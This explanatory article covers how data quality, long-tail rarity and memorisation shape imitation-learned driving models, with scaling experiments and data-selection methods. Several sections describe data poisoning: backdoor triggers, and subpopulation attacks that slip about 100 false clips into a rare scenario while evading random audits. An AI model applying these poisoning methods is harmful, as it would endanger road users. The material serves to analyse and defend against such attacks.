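# How training data quality and data poisoning affect learned driving models in rare scenarios

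## How driving models learn from recorded driving

A driving model is a neural network that turns sensor input into a planned path or control commands, or does part of that work. Older self-driving software used separate modules to perceive the surroundings, predict what other road users would do and plan a path, and engineers designed the interfaces between the modules by hand. Many newer systems are end-to-end, which means that one network turns camera images into a path and engineers train all of its parts together.

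Developers usually train such a network by imitation learning. The training procedure uses demonstrations, which are recorded stretches of driving, and adjusts the network until its predicted path is close to the one the driver took. The network learns whatever patterns the recordings contain, including unintended ones, rather than following written rules for roadworks or cyclists.

### One clip, from the camera to the road

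A 20-second clip might show traffic cones closing part of a lane and the driver slowing down and steering around them. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes how NVIDIA, a chip maker that also develops driving models, handles clips of this kind.

Seven cameras on the car film the street while other sensors record the car's motion. The recorded motion serves as the right answer in training, so a badly calibrated camera or a slightly late clock pairs the picture with the wrong answer. NVIDIA's collection holds 80,000 hours of driving from more than 1,700 cities in 25 countries.

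The car then has to send the clip. According to *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (2026), Tesla relies on event-triggered collection, in which customers' cars send data when a preset event occurs. If the cones trigger none of these events, the car doesn't send the clip, and no later step can recover it.

The next step is curation, which means choosing, weighting, labelling and discarding data before training. NVIDIA's engineers use rules to search for 16 kinds of situation, from a slowing vehicle ahead to a detour around construction objects, and they balance the number of clips of each kind. *AXE* (2026), a technical report for a simulated driving challenge, started from about 10,000 labelled clips and kept 1,400, selected for coverage of scenarios, for known failures and for similarity. It measured similarity with another driving model, which had learned from only about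 1,000 clips of the same collection. If that model cannot distinguish cones from bollards, its similarity scores are a poor guide to which cone clips to keep.

One clip yields several training samples, each with 2 seconds of history and 6 seconds of future. For the cones, the history ends about half a second before the driver starts to slow or steer. To label a sample, a human annotator first watches only the history and notes what might matter. The annotator then watches the rest and discards the sample if the driving was illegal or unsafe. Otherwise, the annotator picks at most one speed decision and at most one steering decision from a fixed list, and writes a short explanation linking cause to decision. Hiding the future at first keeps annotators from explaining a decision by something the driver could not yet have seen. A different annotator checks each label, and auditors recheck 10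 to 20% of them.

Humans have verified only about a tenth of the samples. Large general-purpose models such as GPT-5 label the rest, and *Alpamayo-R1* acknowledges that their labels may get the cause wrong, in which case the driving model can learn quirks of the labelling instead of reasons for braking. NVIDIA now also offers one of its driving models as an automatic labeller for other developers' fleet data, and promises to cut the work from months to days. A systematic mistake in that model can pass into every model that learns from its labels.

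In training, the network receives the 2 seconds of history and has to reproduce what followed. Training minimises the average of −log *p*(*r*, *a* | *o*) over the samples, where *o* is the camera images and past motion, *r* is the written explanation, and *a* is the recorded accelerations and curvatures. This makes the recorded explanation and manoeuvre as probable as possible given the scene. NVIDIA adds a round of reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own attempts and is scored on sound reasoning, agreement between reasoning and path, and avoiding collisions and jerky motion.

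An outsider can interfere at several of these points. Developers often adapt driving models using outside driving logs, downloaded models or third-party pipelines (Shuai, Xie and Zeng, 2026, *BadDreamer*). Anyone who supplies one of these, or a dishonest annotator, can change what the finished model learns without breaking into the developer's computers.

The model does not learn while driving. It turns live images into a path, which a separate controller converts into steering and braking. NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) reports that producing a path from images takes 160 to 190 milliseconds on the vehicle's own computer, during which a car at 50 km/h travels a little over two metres. Developers later collect situations the model handled wrongly, relabel them and retrain the model. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour,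 Patil and colleagues, 2025) describes this loop under its industry name, the data flywheel. The loop depends on a person or program flagging the model's mistakes.

### Where imitation goes wrong

Ordinary driving is monotonous. *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Naumann, Gu et al., 2025) sorted more than 8,000 hours of NVIDIA's recordings by manoeuvre and found 91.8% lane keeping, 5.2% turns and 3% lane changes. In data like these, present speed explains most of future speed. A network can therefore do well in training by holding its speed, but on the road it then brakes too late when the car ahead slows down. Researchers call this the copycat problem. *Learning to Drive in a Day* (KE:SAI, 2026) aims to prevent both this shortcut and another, steering towards the navigation system's route points even when a point lies off the road.

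The drivers' competence also creates a weakness, because their cars spend nearly all of the recorded time in the middle of the lane. A model that drifts half a metre to one side reaches a position that its data hardly cover. Its next prediction is likely to be worse, and the errors compound. This difference between the situations that the model trained on and those it meets while driving is called covariate shift.

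Some situations have more than one right answer. Suppose half the drivers pass an obstacle two metres to the left and half pass two metres to the right. The single prediction with the smallest mean squared error is the average of the two paths, which runs into the obstacle. KE:SAI describes the same effect at forks, where the averaged path runs between the lanes.

Generative driving models deal with this by learning a distribution of paths and drawing a sample from it. One common technique, flow matching, blends a recorded path *a* with random noise *ε* during training to get *t·a* + (1 − *t*)·*ε*, with *t* between 0 and 1. The network learns to predict *a* − *ε*, the direction from the noise to the path. To plan, the model starts from fresh noise and takes small steps in the predicted direction (ten in *Alpamayo-R1*) until it reaches a complete path. Depending on the noise, that path may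 pass the obstacle on the left or the right. The repeated steps take computing time, which *RAPiD* (2026) treats as the main barrier to using such planners in real time. If some of the recorded drivers clipped the obstacle, the distribution also includes paths that clip it, and the model can sample them.

### Three types of generative driving model

A trajectory generator outputs little besides a path. A current example is the model in KE:SAI's November 2026 release, which has 68 million parameters, a small number by present standards. It works from the front camera's current image, an image from one second earlier and the car's speed. It learned purely by imitation from about 1,800 hours of public driving data, in under a day on one machine with eight graphics processors. To keep the network from using the speed and the route points as shortcuts, its developers withheld both until it had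 learned to interpret the scene without them. Even in the last stage of training, three quarters of the samples contained no route points.

Vision-language-action models take images and text and output actions, often with written reasoning. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo 2 Super*, released in August 2026, has 34 billion parameters and learned from roughly 115,000 hours of multi-camera video and 3.7 million reasoning traces. It outputs an explanation and 64 path points covering the next 6.4 seconds. A diffusion component at the end produces the path, so this type of model contains a trajectory generator. The explanation can be wrong as well as the path. NVIDIA's earlier *Alpamayo-R1* reports that a model trained by imitation alone may cite causes that are not in the scene or give an explanation that contradicts its own path.

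A video world model predicts how the scene ahead will develop, as video or as an internal representation. The model in *X-World* (2026) takes recent footage from several cameras and a planned series of actions, and generates the footage that those actions would lead to. *BoschDreams-7V* (2026) lists more than a dozen video world models, including the Waymo World Model, which the robotaxi operator Waymo (2026) built on Genie 3, a general-purpose world model from Google DeepMind. Waymo uses it as a simulator that generates matching camera and lidar data (lidar measures distance with laser light). Other developers pass a world model's prediction to a second module that chooses the path, so if the prediction omits a pedestrian, the chosen path may not account for that person.

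### Rare, difficult and absent

A rare scenario, or edge case, is a situation that makes up a very small share of driving but calls for a different response from routine driving. There is no agreed cut-off for how rare it must be, but *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark built from situations that make up less than 0.03% of driving. The long tail is the large set of such scenarios, each improbable but together common enough to matter for safety.

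Rare scenarios are often difficult, but a scenario can be one without the other. Any attentive driver can handle a sofa on an empty road in daylight, though it is rare, while a large fleet records difficult turns across heavy oncoming traffic every day. Benchmarks can make rarity and difficulty hard to tell apart. For example, NVIDIA chose the 75 simulated scenarios for *Alpamayo-R1* for their dense interactions between road users, which make the scenarios demanding but don't show how often they occur.

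A situation can be common on the road and still be missing from a dataset. Night driving accounts for about 9% of the recordings that Naumann and colleagues used, but a dataset collected only by day would have none. Developers can give rare clips more weight in training, but they have to record or generate missing ones. Waymo generates situations that its fleet has never directly observed, and its published simulations include a tornado and an elephant.

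### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

An open-loop test compares a predicted path with a recorded one without letting the model drive. A common measure is the average displacement error, the mean distance in metres between predicted and recorded positions over the next few seconds. The final displacement error uses only the last position. For models that sample paths, testers often draw six and count only the closest, so a model can score well even if the other five were bad. Xu and colleagues object that measuring distance to a single recording also penalises sensible alternatives, such as swerving left when the recorded driver went right.

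In a closed-loop test the model drives, in simulation or on a road, so its actions change what it sees next. Closed-loop and open-loop results can differ. Naumann and colleagues trained the same simple camera-based model on between 16 and 8,192 hours of driving. The open-loop error kept falling as the data increased, and the final displacement error fell from 0.936 to 0.912 metres between 4,096 and 8,192 hours. When models drove in a simulator, the average distance before the car left the drivable area grew with the data only up to 256 hours, then levelled off at around one kilometre. Varying the training images and enlarging the planning part of the network did not increase this distance.

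The researchers attribute the gap partly to covariate shift. An open-loop test returns the model to the human driver's position before every prediction, so it never shows the model drifting away from the human's path. Their closed-loop evidence comes from only two highway scenarios with very little traffic. It shows that better open-loop results can fail to improve driving, but not how large the gap would be in a city.

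Closed-loop simulation also has weaknesses. In AlpaSim, the simulator that NVIDIA used for *Alpamayo-R1*, other cars and pedestrians repeat their recorded movements whatever the tested car does. The samples are also small. NVIDIA reported 25% fewer close encounters than for a model without reasoning, but the rates were 3% and 4% of 75 scenarios. That difference is less than one scenario, and it is smaller than the stated uncertainties of two to three percentage points.

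### Four ways for data to be poor

The clip with the cones can illustrate all four faults. Cases can be missing, as when the dataset has cones by day but none at night. A label can be wrong. For example, the explanation attached to the clip might give a red light as the reason for slowing. The demonstration can be bad even if every label is accurate, as when the driver swings into oncoming traffic to get past. A model trained to imitate the driver will copy that manoeuvre. Finally, someone may have tampered with the clip, its labels or its recorded path.

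Data poisoning means deliberately changing training data so that the trained model misbehaves. An attacker may not need to break into a developer's systems, because they can publish a poisoned dataset and wait for developers to download it. A single poisoned clip can look exactly like an honest mistake, but poisoned clips are harder to find by random audit. Accidental errors occur wherever the process that produces the data is weak, so a random audit gives a fair estimate of how many there are. An attacker chooses which clips to change and can keep their number small. If 50 clips in 100,000 are poisoned, a random audit of 1,000 has about a 60% chance of including none of them. Ordinary tests may also miss poisoning, because some attacks install a backdoor, which makes the model misbehave only when a cue chosen by the attacker, called the trigger, appears.

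Developers can protect their data in two general ways. They can record provenance, meaning where each piece of data came from and what was done to it, and they can run integrity checks, which test that data are accurate or have not been altered without authorisation. ISO/PAS 8800, an international specification for AI safety in road vehicles, lists integrity, traceability, correctness and completeness among the properties a dataset should have. Abbaspour and colleagues turn such properties into tests that a dataset passes or fails. One rule requires at least 10,000 images, all annotated, so a set of 11,000 images with 9,500 annotated fails. This kind of test detects missing labels, but it would pass 11,000 images that were all labelled wrongly.

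## Why theory expects rare scenarios to depend most on the data

Training usually minimises the average loss over all examples. Suppose driving consists of separate scenarios, where scenario *i* has probability *p*ᵢ and the model's mean loss on it is *ℓ*ᵢ. The expected loss is then the sum of *p*ᵢ·*ℓ*ᵢ over all scenarios. If the loss on one example cannot exceed *B*, a scenario of probability *p* adds at most *pB* to the total. For an error rate, *B* is 1, so failing every time in a scenario with a probability of 0.01% adds only 0.01 percentage points to the overall error. The logarithmic loss used in imitation learning has no fixed upper limit, but the scenario's mean loss is still weighted by *p*.

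*Driving The Long Tail* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) gives the example of a fallen motorcycle rider lying in the road and facing oncoming traffic. A model could fail in every version of this scene and still have a low average loss and a long mean time between failures.

The same arithmetic slows training. In *Minimizing the Maximal Loss*, Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler (2016) trained a network to detect faces. Once its training error had fallen to about 0.13%, only one image in 769 could still improve it. Ordinary training had not eliminated the remaining errors after 14,000 passes through the data. A version that chose about half of its images according to past mistakes eliminated them in 30 passes, and its error on new images was 0.14% instead of 0.35%. However, they had first removed every image that an earlier network misclassified, so the second method had practically no wrong labels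 to concentrate on.

### How much driving stays unseen

A simple model of the long tail gives an estimate of how quickly more data helps. In this model, the *i*-th most common scenario has probability *p*ᵢ = *i*^(−*β*)/*Z*, where *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. If the list of scenarios is endless, this requires *β* to be above 1. The closer *β* is to 1, the larger the share of driving that lies in the tail. The estimate also assumes that the examples are independent and free of noise, and that the driving model handles a scenario correctly once that scenario has appeared in its training data.

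1. The chance that *n* examples contain no instance of scenario *i* is (1 − *p*ᵢ)^*n*, or approximately e^(−*n*·*p*ᵢ). It is close to 0 if *n*·*p*ᵢ is well above 1 and close to 1 if *n*·*p*ᵢ is well below 1.
2. The boundary between seen and unseen scenarios therefore lies near the rank *k* at which *n*·*p*ₖ = 1. Solving for *k* gives *k* = (*n*/*Z*)^(1/*β*).
3. The scenarios beyond rank *k* have a combined probability of about *k*^(−(*β*−1)) / ((*β*−1)·*Z*), which follows from replacing the sum with an integral.
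4. Inserting *k* from step 2 shows that the unseen share shrinks in proportion to *n*^(−(*β*−1)/*β*).

Zou, Gong and colleagues (2026) prove this result in *Effective Frontiers*. They also show that the curve falls with the same exponent if the model needs several examples of a scenario instead of one. A model that needs ten examples requires roughly ten times as much data.

With *β* = 1.25 the exponent is 0.2, so cutting the share of driving in unseen scenarios to a tenth takes 100,000 times as much data. Under the formula, that share is about 7% after a million examples and 0.7% after 100 billion.

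Real clips are not independent. If the 400 clips of a rare scenario come from a handful of roadworks sites, they cover less than the formula assumes. Developers can also target rare scenarios when they collect data, and *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites driving experiments in which adding rare scenarios helped more than adding random ones.

### Noise from ordinary driving

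A second post by Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail*, adds the effect of uncertainty. Many ordinary situations have more than one right answer, but a recording contains only the driver's choice. Training pushes the model towards whichever choice comes next in the data, even if it has already learned the right probabilities. These pushes average out to zero, but they still disturb the parameters that the model needs for rare scenarios.

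The argument depends on the ratio of the useful signal to this noise. After *T* training steps with one example each, a scenario of probability *p* has appeared about *pT* times. Each appearance moves the relevant parameter in the same direction, so the signal grows in proportion to *pT*. The noise behaves like a random walk and grows only with the square root of *T*. It also spreads over the *d* dimensions of the input, which leaves about √(*T*/*d*) in the signal's direction. The ratio of signal to noise is therefore about *p*·√(*Td*), which reaches 1 when *T* is about 1/(*d*·*p*²). Without noise, the scenario has to appear only once, which takes about 1/*p* examples.

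To turn this into a learning curve, let *ε* be the combined probability of all scenarios rarer than the one at rank *i*. By step 3 above, *ε* is proportional to *i*^(−(*β*−1)), and *p*ᵢ is proportional to *i*^(−*β*), so *p*ᵢ is proportional to *ε*^(*β*/(*β*−1)). Substituting this into 1/(*d*·*p*²) gives an error that shrinks as *T*^(−(*β*−1)/2*β*), with half the exponent of the noise-free case.

| *β* | Exponent without noise | Data for a tenfold cut in error | Exponent with noise | Data for a tenfold cut in error |
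|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 10^2 times | 0.25 | 10^4 times |
| 1.5 | 0.33 | 10^3 times | 0.17 | 10^6 times |
| 1.25 | 0.2 | 10^5 times | 0.1 | 10^10 times |

The last row depends on a very specific construction. Nine tenths of the examples belong to one common type with two equally correct labels, and a coin flip decides which one is used in training. The remaining tenth consists of rare examples whose probabilities follow the power law, each with one fixed label that can be unrelated to the labels of all the others. The network has a single hidden layer and learns by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts its parameters slightly after each example or small batch. The paper describes its result as rigorous, but the appendix only estimates the typical size of signal and noise and doesn't prove how a whole training run behaves. The paper also doesn't estimate *β* for driving, so 1.25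 is an illustration.

Because of the factor *d*, the result applies only to scenarios rarer than 1/*d*. For a more common scenario, the formula gives fewer than 1/*p* steps, and by then the scenario has probably not appeared at all. In that range, missing data limits learning and noise adds little. The post also attributes slow learning to information-theoretic limits, a stronger claim than its own construction supports. Every rare example has a fixed, correct label, so a lookup table could learn it after seeing it once. The slowness therefore comes from training one network by gradient descent on everything at once.

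A different training method can avoid the halving. Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025), in *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, study a linear model fit by least squares to examples with noisy labels. Their error bound keeps the noise-free exponent and adds separate terms for the noise, which shrink as each feature appears more often. But their proof for noisy labels requires *β* above 2, so it doesn't cover the heavy tail in the example.

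Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz, both of Mobileye, have a commercial interest in the conclusion. Their investor presentation, *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*, lists them as the company's chief executive and chief technology officer and contrasts Mobileye's system of several AI components with Tesla's end-to-end approach. Ten years earlier, their paper *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training* (2016) made a related case, arguing that end-to-end training can need exponentially more examples than a modular system. Mobileye's *Diagnosing the long tail* presents the 2026 posts as the scientific background to the company's products, including Meteor, a tool that searches for rare failures. Anyone can check the algebra, but the commercial interest is a reason to look closely at the choice of assumptions.

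### Why single examples matter

The derivations so far treat a scenario as either learned or not learned. In *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, Feldman (2019) asks what a learning algorithm should do with a scenario it has seen exactly once. The paper concerns classification, where a model assigns a label to each input, and treats the data as a mixture of many groups whose frequencies have a long tail. A model has memorised a training example if it labels that example correctly but probably would not have if the example had been left out of the training data.

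If a group has only one example among *n*, its true frequency may be around 1/*n*. It will then appear about once in every *n* future inputs, and memorising the example improves accuracy by about 1/*n*. But the example may also be a freak case that will practically never recur, in which case memorising it gains nothing. One example is not enough to tell which it is, so an algorithm can only keep the useful cases by memorising the freak ones as well.

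Feldman's theorem gives a lower bound on the error that an algorithm adds by not fitting training examples that are the only one of their group. The algorithm's expected error is at least the best achievable error plus *τ*₁ times the expected number of these examples that it gets wrong, where *τ*₁ is the expected frequency of a group, given that it appeared exactly once among the *n* training examples. In one calculation, 50,000 examples come from 50,000 groups whose frequencies are proportional to 1/*i*. About 17% of the examples are then the only one of their group, and *τ*₁ is about 0.47/*n*. An algorithm that doesn't fit them has an error about 7 percentage points above the optimum, which is about 15% for ten equally common classes. If no groups have frequencies near 1/*n*, the added error is negligible.

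The same rule applies to wrong labels. When a group has only one example, the best policy is to accept its recorded label as long as that label is more likely to be right than any other, so the algorithm memorises the mistakes too. In a large group, the algorithm can identify a wrong label from the other examples. Suppose that there are only two possible labels, 5% of labels are wrong at random, and the model follows the majority in each group. The model then has a 5% chance of learning the wrong label for a group with one example, a 0.7% chance for a group with three, and about a 0.1% chance for a group with five.

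If a driving model's training data contains only one clip of cones at night and the driver in it behaves badly, no similar clips counter the bad example. Such clips are also difficult to remove automatically. *SoK* (2023), a survey of research on memorisation, points out that mislabelled examples are statistically indistinguishable during training from useful examples of rare groups. A filter that deletes hard-to-fit clips is therefore likely to delete good rare clips along with the bad ones.

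Experiments in image recognition support the theory. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020), Feldman and Zhang looked for memorised examples in standard image collections. According to the summary in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, they found a mixture of mislabelled images and correctly labelled but unusual ones, and removing the memorised examples made the models significantly less accurate. They also found many pairs of similar, unusual images, one in the training set and one in the test set, where the model's accuracy on the test image depended on having seen the other in training. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) cautions that memorising can reduce accuracy when many labels are wrong, and that it's unclear how far the formal results apply to more typical datasets.

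### A hundred false clips

Random mistakes rarely make up the majority of a group once it has a few examples, but an attacker can put all the false examples into the same group. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020) introduced this as a separate type of attack. The attacker adds examples that look like members of one group but have the wrong label, to make the model fail on that group and work normally elsewhere. Unlike a backdoor, the attack needs no trigger, because the model fails on natural members of the group.

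Their theoretical result builds on Feldman's mixture of groups and assumes that the model decides about each group using only that group's examples. If the smallest group makes up a share *α* of *n* examples, and *αn* is reasonably large, fewer than 2*αn* false examples are almost always enough to change what the model learns about that group. A model that minimises its training error within a group has to follow the majority of examples there, so the attacker only needs to outnumber the genuine ones. The number required depends on the size of the group, and more examples of other groups don't raise it.

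In a dataset of 4 million clips, a scenario that accounts for 0.01% of the data has 400 clips. If an attacker adds 100 false clips of that scenario, they make up 20% of its 500 clips but only 0.0025% of the whole dataset. A random audit of 1,000 clips would have about a 2.5% chance of including any of them. If the attacker instead added 100 false clips of lane keeping, which accounts for about nine tenths of the dataset, they would make up only about 0.003% of the clips of that manoeuvre.

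What a 20% share does depends on how the model learns:

- A classifier that follows the majority would ignore the false clips. Under the theorem, an attacker could need up to 800 of them, which is still only 0.02% of the dataset.
- A model that predicts the average path would shift. If the genuine drivers pass an obstacle two metres to the left and the false clips pass it two metres to the right, the average moves from 2 metres to 1.2 metres.
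- A generative driving model that reproduces the distribution accurately would choose the false path about one time in five.

A generative model could therefore copy the attacker's manoeuvre well before the false clips formed a majority. These figures are based on the assumption that the model learns about the scenario only from the scenario's own 500 clips. The experiments with poisoned driving models test how far that assumption is true in practice.

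### Help from common cases

Real scenarios overlap, so a model that has learned from common cases to steer around parked cars and stop for pedestrians has already learned much of what is needed to handle cones at night. The Mobileye construction rules out this transfer by giving each rare example its own direction and a label that can be unrelated to the others.

In earlier work, Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler showed how much common examples can reduce the number of rare examples needed. They consider only the models a network could become that do well on common examples. If each of these models has an error on the rare examples that is either at most *ε* or above some larger value *c*, the number of rare examples needed grows with 1/*c* instead of 1/*ε*. In their face-detection illustration *c* is 1/8, so for a target error of 0.1% this change alone reduces the number by a factor of 125. The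 benefit depends on the quality of the few rare examples, because training has to fit nearly all of them. They expect it to disappear if bad examples outnumber the rare ones.

Whether a network can combine what it has learned depends on its architecture. Zhou and colleagues trained networks to add up the values of three images. Some symbols appeared exactly once in training, and the test combined two of them in a way the networks had never seen. Networks that processed each image separately had a test loss between 0.14 and 0.18, while one that processed all three together had a loss of 23. When the researchers discouraged memorisation, the losses of the first group rose to between 0.64 and 2.9. A driving network may or may not separate cones from darkness in this way. If it does, it could learn a mistake about cones from one false clip and repeat it wherever cones appear.

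Common cases can also protect a rare group against false examples. *Fragile Giants* (Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues, 2024) reports 1,626 poisoning experiments with census records, online comments and photographs of faces. The smallest groups of comments and faces were hard to poison, with accuracy falling by only 4 and 9 percentage points on average, although the simple theory predicts that any group should fail once most of its labels are wrong. The researchers attribute this to the models not extending the false labels to the whole group. According to Gupta and colleagues, *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (Rose, Suya and Evans, 2023) found no correlation between a group's size and its vulnerability in simpler linear models.

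This protection weakened as models grew. For one group of 314 comments, with two false labels for every correct one, accuracy fell by 2 percentage points in the smallest language model that Gupta and colleagues tested and by 82 points in a larger one. The larger model could fit the group separately from its neighbours, as it would also have to do to learn a correct response that differs from the common one. A scenario's sensitivity to bad data therefore depends on its rarity, on whether it calls for a different response from similar common scenarios, and on whether the model is large enough to learn the difference.

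Pretraining, in which a network first learns from a large general dataset, can also help. It can teach the network concepts such as "person" or "motorcycle" before any training on driving data, and Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua list it among the ways to strengthen the signal from rare cases. But it doesn't remove the sensitivity to false examples. Jagielski and colleagues took an image classifier pretrained on a large photo collection and continued training all of its layers on data with as many false examples as genuine ones in the attacked group. In the five worst-affected groups, the error rate rose by 62 percentage points on average, while accuracy elsewhere fell by 1.3%. For a much smaller network without pretraining, the rise was 33 points. Because the networks also differ in size, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining, but it gives no sign that pretraining protects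 against false examples.

Restricting which parts of the network could change reduced the damage. In a test on photographs of faces, Jagielski and colleagues found that the error rate in the five worst-affected groups rose by 13 points when they trained only the last layer of a pretrained network, compared with 39 points when they trained every layer. However, the restricted network was less accurate before any attack, with an accuracy of 85% compared with 96% for the fully trained network.

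## Experiments that change the amount and mix of training data

The theory predicts that adding more data of the usual mix improves a model's driving in rare scenarios slowly, while adding clips of those scenarios should improve it much faster. To test this, researchers train the same driving model several times and change how much data it receives or what the data contain.

### How error falls as data grows

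For *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2024) collected about 4 million demonstrations, or 30,000 hours of driving, from the Chinese carmaker Li Auto. They trained one end-to-end model on six amounts of this data, from 10,000 demonstrations to the full set. The model takes camera images and lidar and predicts the car's path for the next 6 seconds.

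On 1,300 test demonstrations, the open-loop error followed the curve *Y* = 0.6833·*X*^(−0.188), where *X* is the number of training demonstrations and *Y* is the average displacement error on a normalised scale. On this curve, ten times as much data cuts the error by 35%, and halving the error takes about 40 times as much data.

The exponent is similar to those in the theory of slow learning in the tail, but it can't show which version of that theory is right, because the simple model gives 0.188 both for *β* = 1.23 without noise and for *β* = 1.6 with noise. The curve also averages over all kinds of driving, so it doesn't show how fast the error falls in any one rare scenario.

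Naumann and colleagues fitted separate curves for different manoeuvres. Lane keeping, by far the most common, improved fastest. With 8,192 hours of data, the final displacement error was 0.88 metres for lane keeping, 1.54 metres for lane changes and 1.73 metres for turns. The researchers kept the mix of road types, weather and time of day the same at every dataset size, so the experiment shows the effect of collecting more data without changing that mix.

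Their overall curve has a floor, an error that would remain even with unlimited data, which is only about 7% below the error at 8,192 hours. They estimate that a further 1% improvement would take about 4,000 more hours, 3% about 29,000 and 5% about 273,000. Li Auto's curve has no floor, and if it applied to the same model, a 5% improvement would take only about 2,600 more hours. Forecasts of how much data a developer needs therefore depend heavily on the assumed shape of the curve. The forecasts that Naumann and colleagues could check were mostly too optimistic. For example, a curve fitted to the smaller datasets predicted that 4,793 hours would be enough to reach an error that actually took 8,192 hours.

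The floor also depends on the model. With an image-processing part about twice as large, the network matched the smaller model's best result using about 3,000 hours of data. It needed 78% less data for lane changes and 64% less for lane keeping. A small network can therefore limit progress on less common manoeuvres even when the data contain enough examples of them.

### Why safety may stop improving first

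Zheng and colleagues also let their models drive in 100 scenes reconstructed from recordings, where the camera view changes as the simulated car moves. Scores for navigation and efficiency rose steadily with the amount of data, while compliance with traffic rules rose unevenly. Safety and comfort improved quickly at first, then more slowly between 200,000 and 700,000 demonstrations (roughly 1,500 to 5,000 hours). The researchers suggest that once the predicted path is close to the human driver's, further small corrections rarely affect safety.

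The slowdown came much later than the plateau that Naumann and colleagues found at 256 hours in their two highway scenarios. The two studies differ in model, simulator and measure of success, so the hours aren't directly comparable. A set of 100 scenes is too small to detect a modest change in an uncommon kind of crash. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their closed-loop scenes don't fully match their open-loop test, which may explain part of the difference between the open-loop and closed-loop results.

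Experiments on the internal activity of driving models may explain the slowdown. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* studied imitation models trained on up to about 80,000 recorded scenes, described by vehicle positions and maps instead of images. The models' driving scores levelled off after about 20,000 scenes. The study then trained probes, which are simple classifiers that take a network's internal activity as input, to predict where a surrounding vehicle would be one to four seconds later. If a probe predicts this better from the internal activity than from the raw input, the network has computed something about where the vehicle is going.

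This advantage stopped growing at around 10,000 scenes. More data helped the models ignore distant vehicles, but it didn't help them distinguish nearby vehicles that were approaching from those moving away. In simulated runs that ended in a collision, the signal for the area next to the car became strong only in the last second, too late to avoid the crash.

The signal may come late partly because the researchers analysed runs that ended in collisions, and a model that recognises a danger early is more likely to avoid a collision. They did show that the predictions affect planning. When they altered an imitation model's internal prediction for another vehicle, the planned path changed in 36 of 59 cases.

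### Adding clips of the weak scenarios

Because safety gains had slowed, Zheng and colleagues changed the mix of data instead of the amount. They sorted 2 million demonstrations into 23 scenario types and picked two that the model handled badly. Judging by the labels, one is changing lanes when leaving for a side road and the other is joining a highway from a side road. They added more clips of these two types while keeping the total number of demonstrations constant.

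| Scenario type | Clips of this type | Average displacement error | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane change for a side road | 4,972 | 0.788 | |
| | 7,218 | 0.711 | 9.7% |
| | 21,836 | 0.529 | 32.9% |
| Side road to highway | 643 | 0.786 | |
| | 1,485 | 0.653 | 16.9% |
| | 2,569 | 0.593 | 24.6% |

The paper describes the two steps as doubling and quadrupling the data, but the first step added 45% more data for one type and 131% more for the other. It also gives the last reduction as 22.8%, although its error figures give 24.6%.

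In the second type, adding 1,926 clips cut the error by about a quarter. If this type followed the overall curve, the same improvement would require about 4.5 times as much data of every kind, or about 7 million more demonstrations. This is the clearest evidence from driving that targeted collection is more efficient than general collection.

This result comes from an open-loop test, so it doesn't show that the car would have fewer accidents. Both scenario types are also ordinary manoeuvres that happen to be scarce in the dataset. Thousands of other clips closely resemble a lane change, which may make a few extra examples of one more useful than a few extra examples of a fallen motorcycle rider. The paper reports the new errors for only these two types, so the results don't rule out harm to the other 21. Any such harm was probably small, because the extra clips replaced less than 1% of the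 dataset.

Another experiment tested how well a model handles scenarios it has never trained on. The researchers removed two types from the training data: steering around an obstacle on a highway, and waiting to turn. With 50,000 demonstrations, errors in these types were clearly larger than in similar types kept in training. With 2 million, the gap narrowed sharply, and the error for highway obstacles was lower than for the comparison types. The researchers' explanation is that the model had learned high-speed driving and low-speed steering around obstacles separately and could combine them. This supports the argument that common cases can help with rare ones, at least when a rare case combines familiar parts.

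### MOSAIC: choosing clips by expected gain

Developers with many kinds of clips need to decide how many of each to add. Dimlioglu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems*, propose a method called MOSAIC, developed at NVIDIA. It works in three steps:

1. **Group and rank the clips.** The main experiments group clips by city (Boston, Las Vegas, Pittsburgh and Singapore). Within each group, the method ranks clips by how well the current model performs on them.
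2. **Estimate a curve for each group.** The developers add a small number of clips from one group, train the model briefly and measure the change in its overall score. They do this twice per group, for example with 200 and 400 clips. They then fit the curve *a*(1 − e^(−*n*/*τ*)), where *n* is the number of clips added, *a* is the most that the group can ever contribute, and *τ* determines how quickly its contribution runs out.
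3. **Add clips one at a time.** The method takes the next clip from whichever group has the greatest expected gain, and repeats this until it reaches the budget.

Suppose that group A has *a* = 4 points and *τ* = 200 clips, while group B has *a* = 6 and *τ* = 1,000. After *n* clips from a group, the expected gain from the next one is approximately (*a*/*τ*)·e^(−*n*/*τ*). The first clip from A adds an expected 0.02 points and the first from B adds 0.006, so the method starts with A. After about 240 clips, the gain from A has also fallen to 0.006, and the method then draws from both groups so that their next gains stay equal. With a budget of 1,000 clips, it takes about 367 from A and 633 from B, for an expected gain of 6.2 points. A random draw of 1,000 clips from a pool of 10% A and 90% B would gain about 5.1.

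The researchers tested MOSAIC on public driving data with a planner that chooses among 16,384 stored paths. The score, which runs from 0 to 100, multiplies four measures (avoiding at-fault collisions, staying on the drivable area, driving in the right direction and obeying traffic lights) by a weighted average of five others, including progress and comfort.

With 4,000 added clips, MOSAIC reached 84.3 points, compared with 80.4 for random selection. MOSAIC matched the random result with 18% as many clips. In a second dataset, from which its creators had already removed trivial driving, MOSAIC needed 37% as many clips to match the result from 1,600 random clips. When the researchers grouped that dataset by written descriptions of the clips, 2,400 clips were enough to match a model trained on all 4,141.

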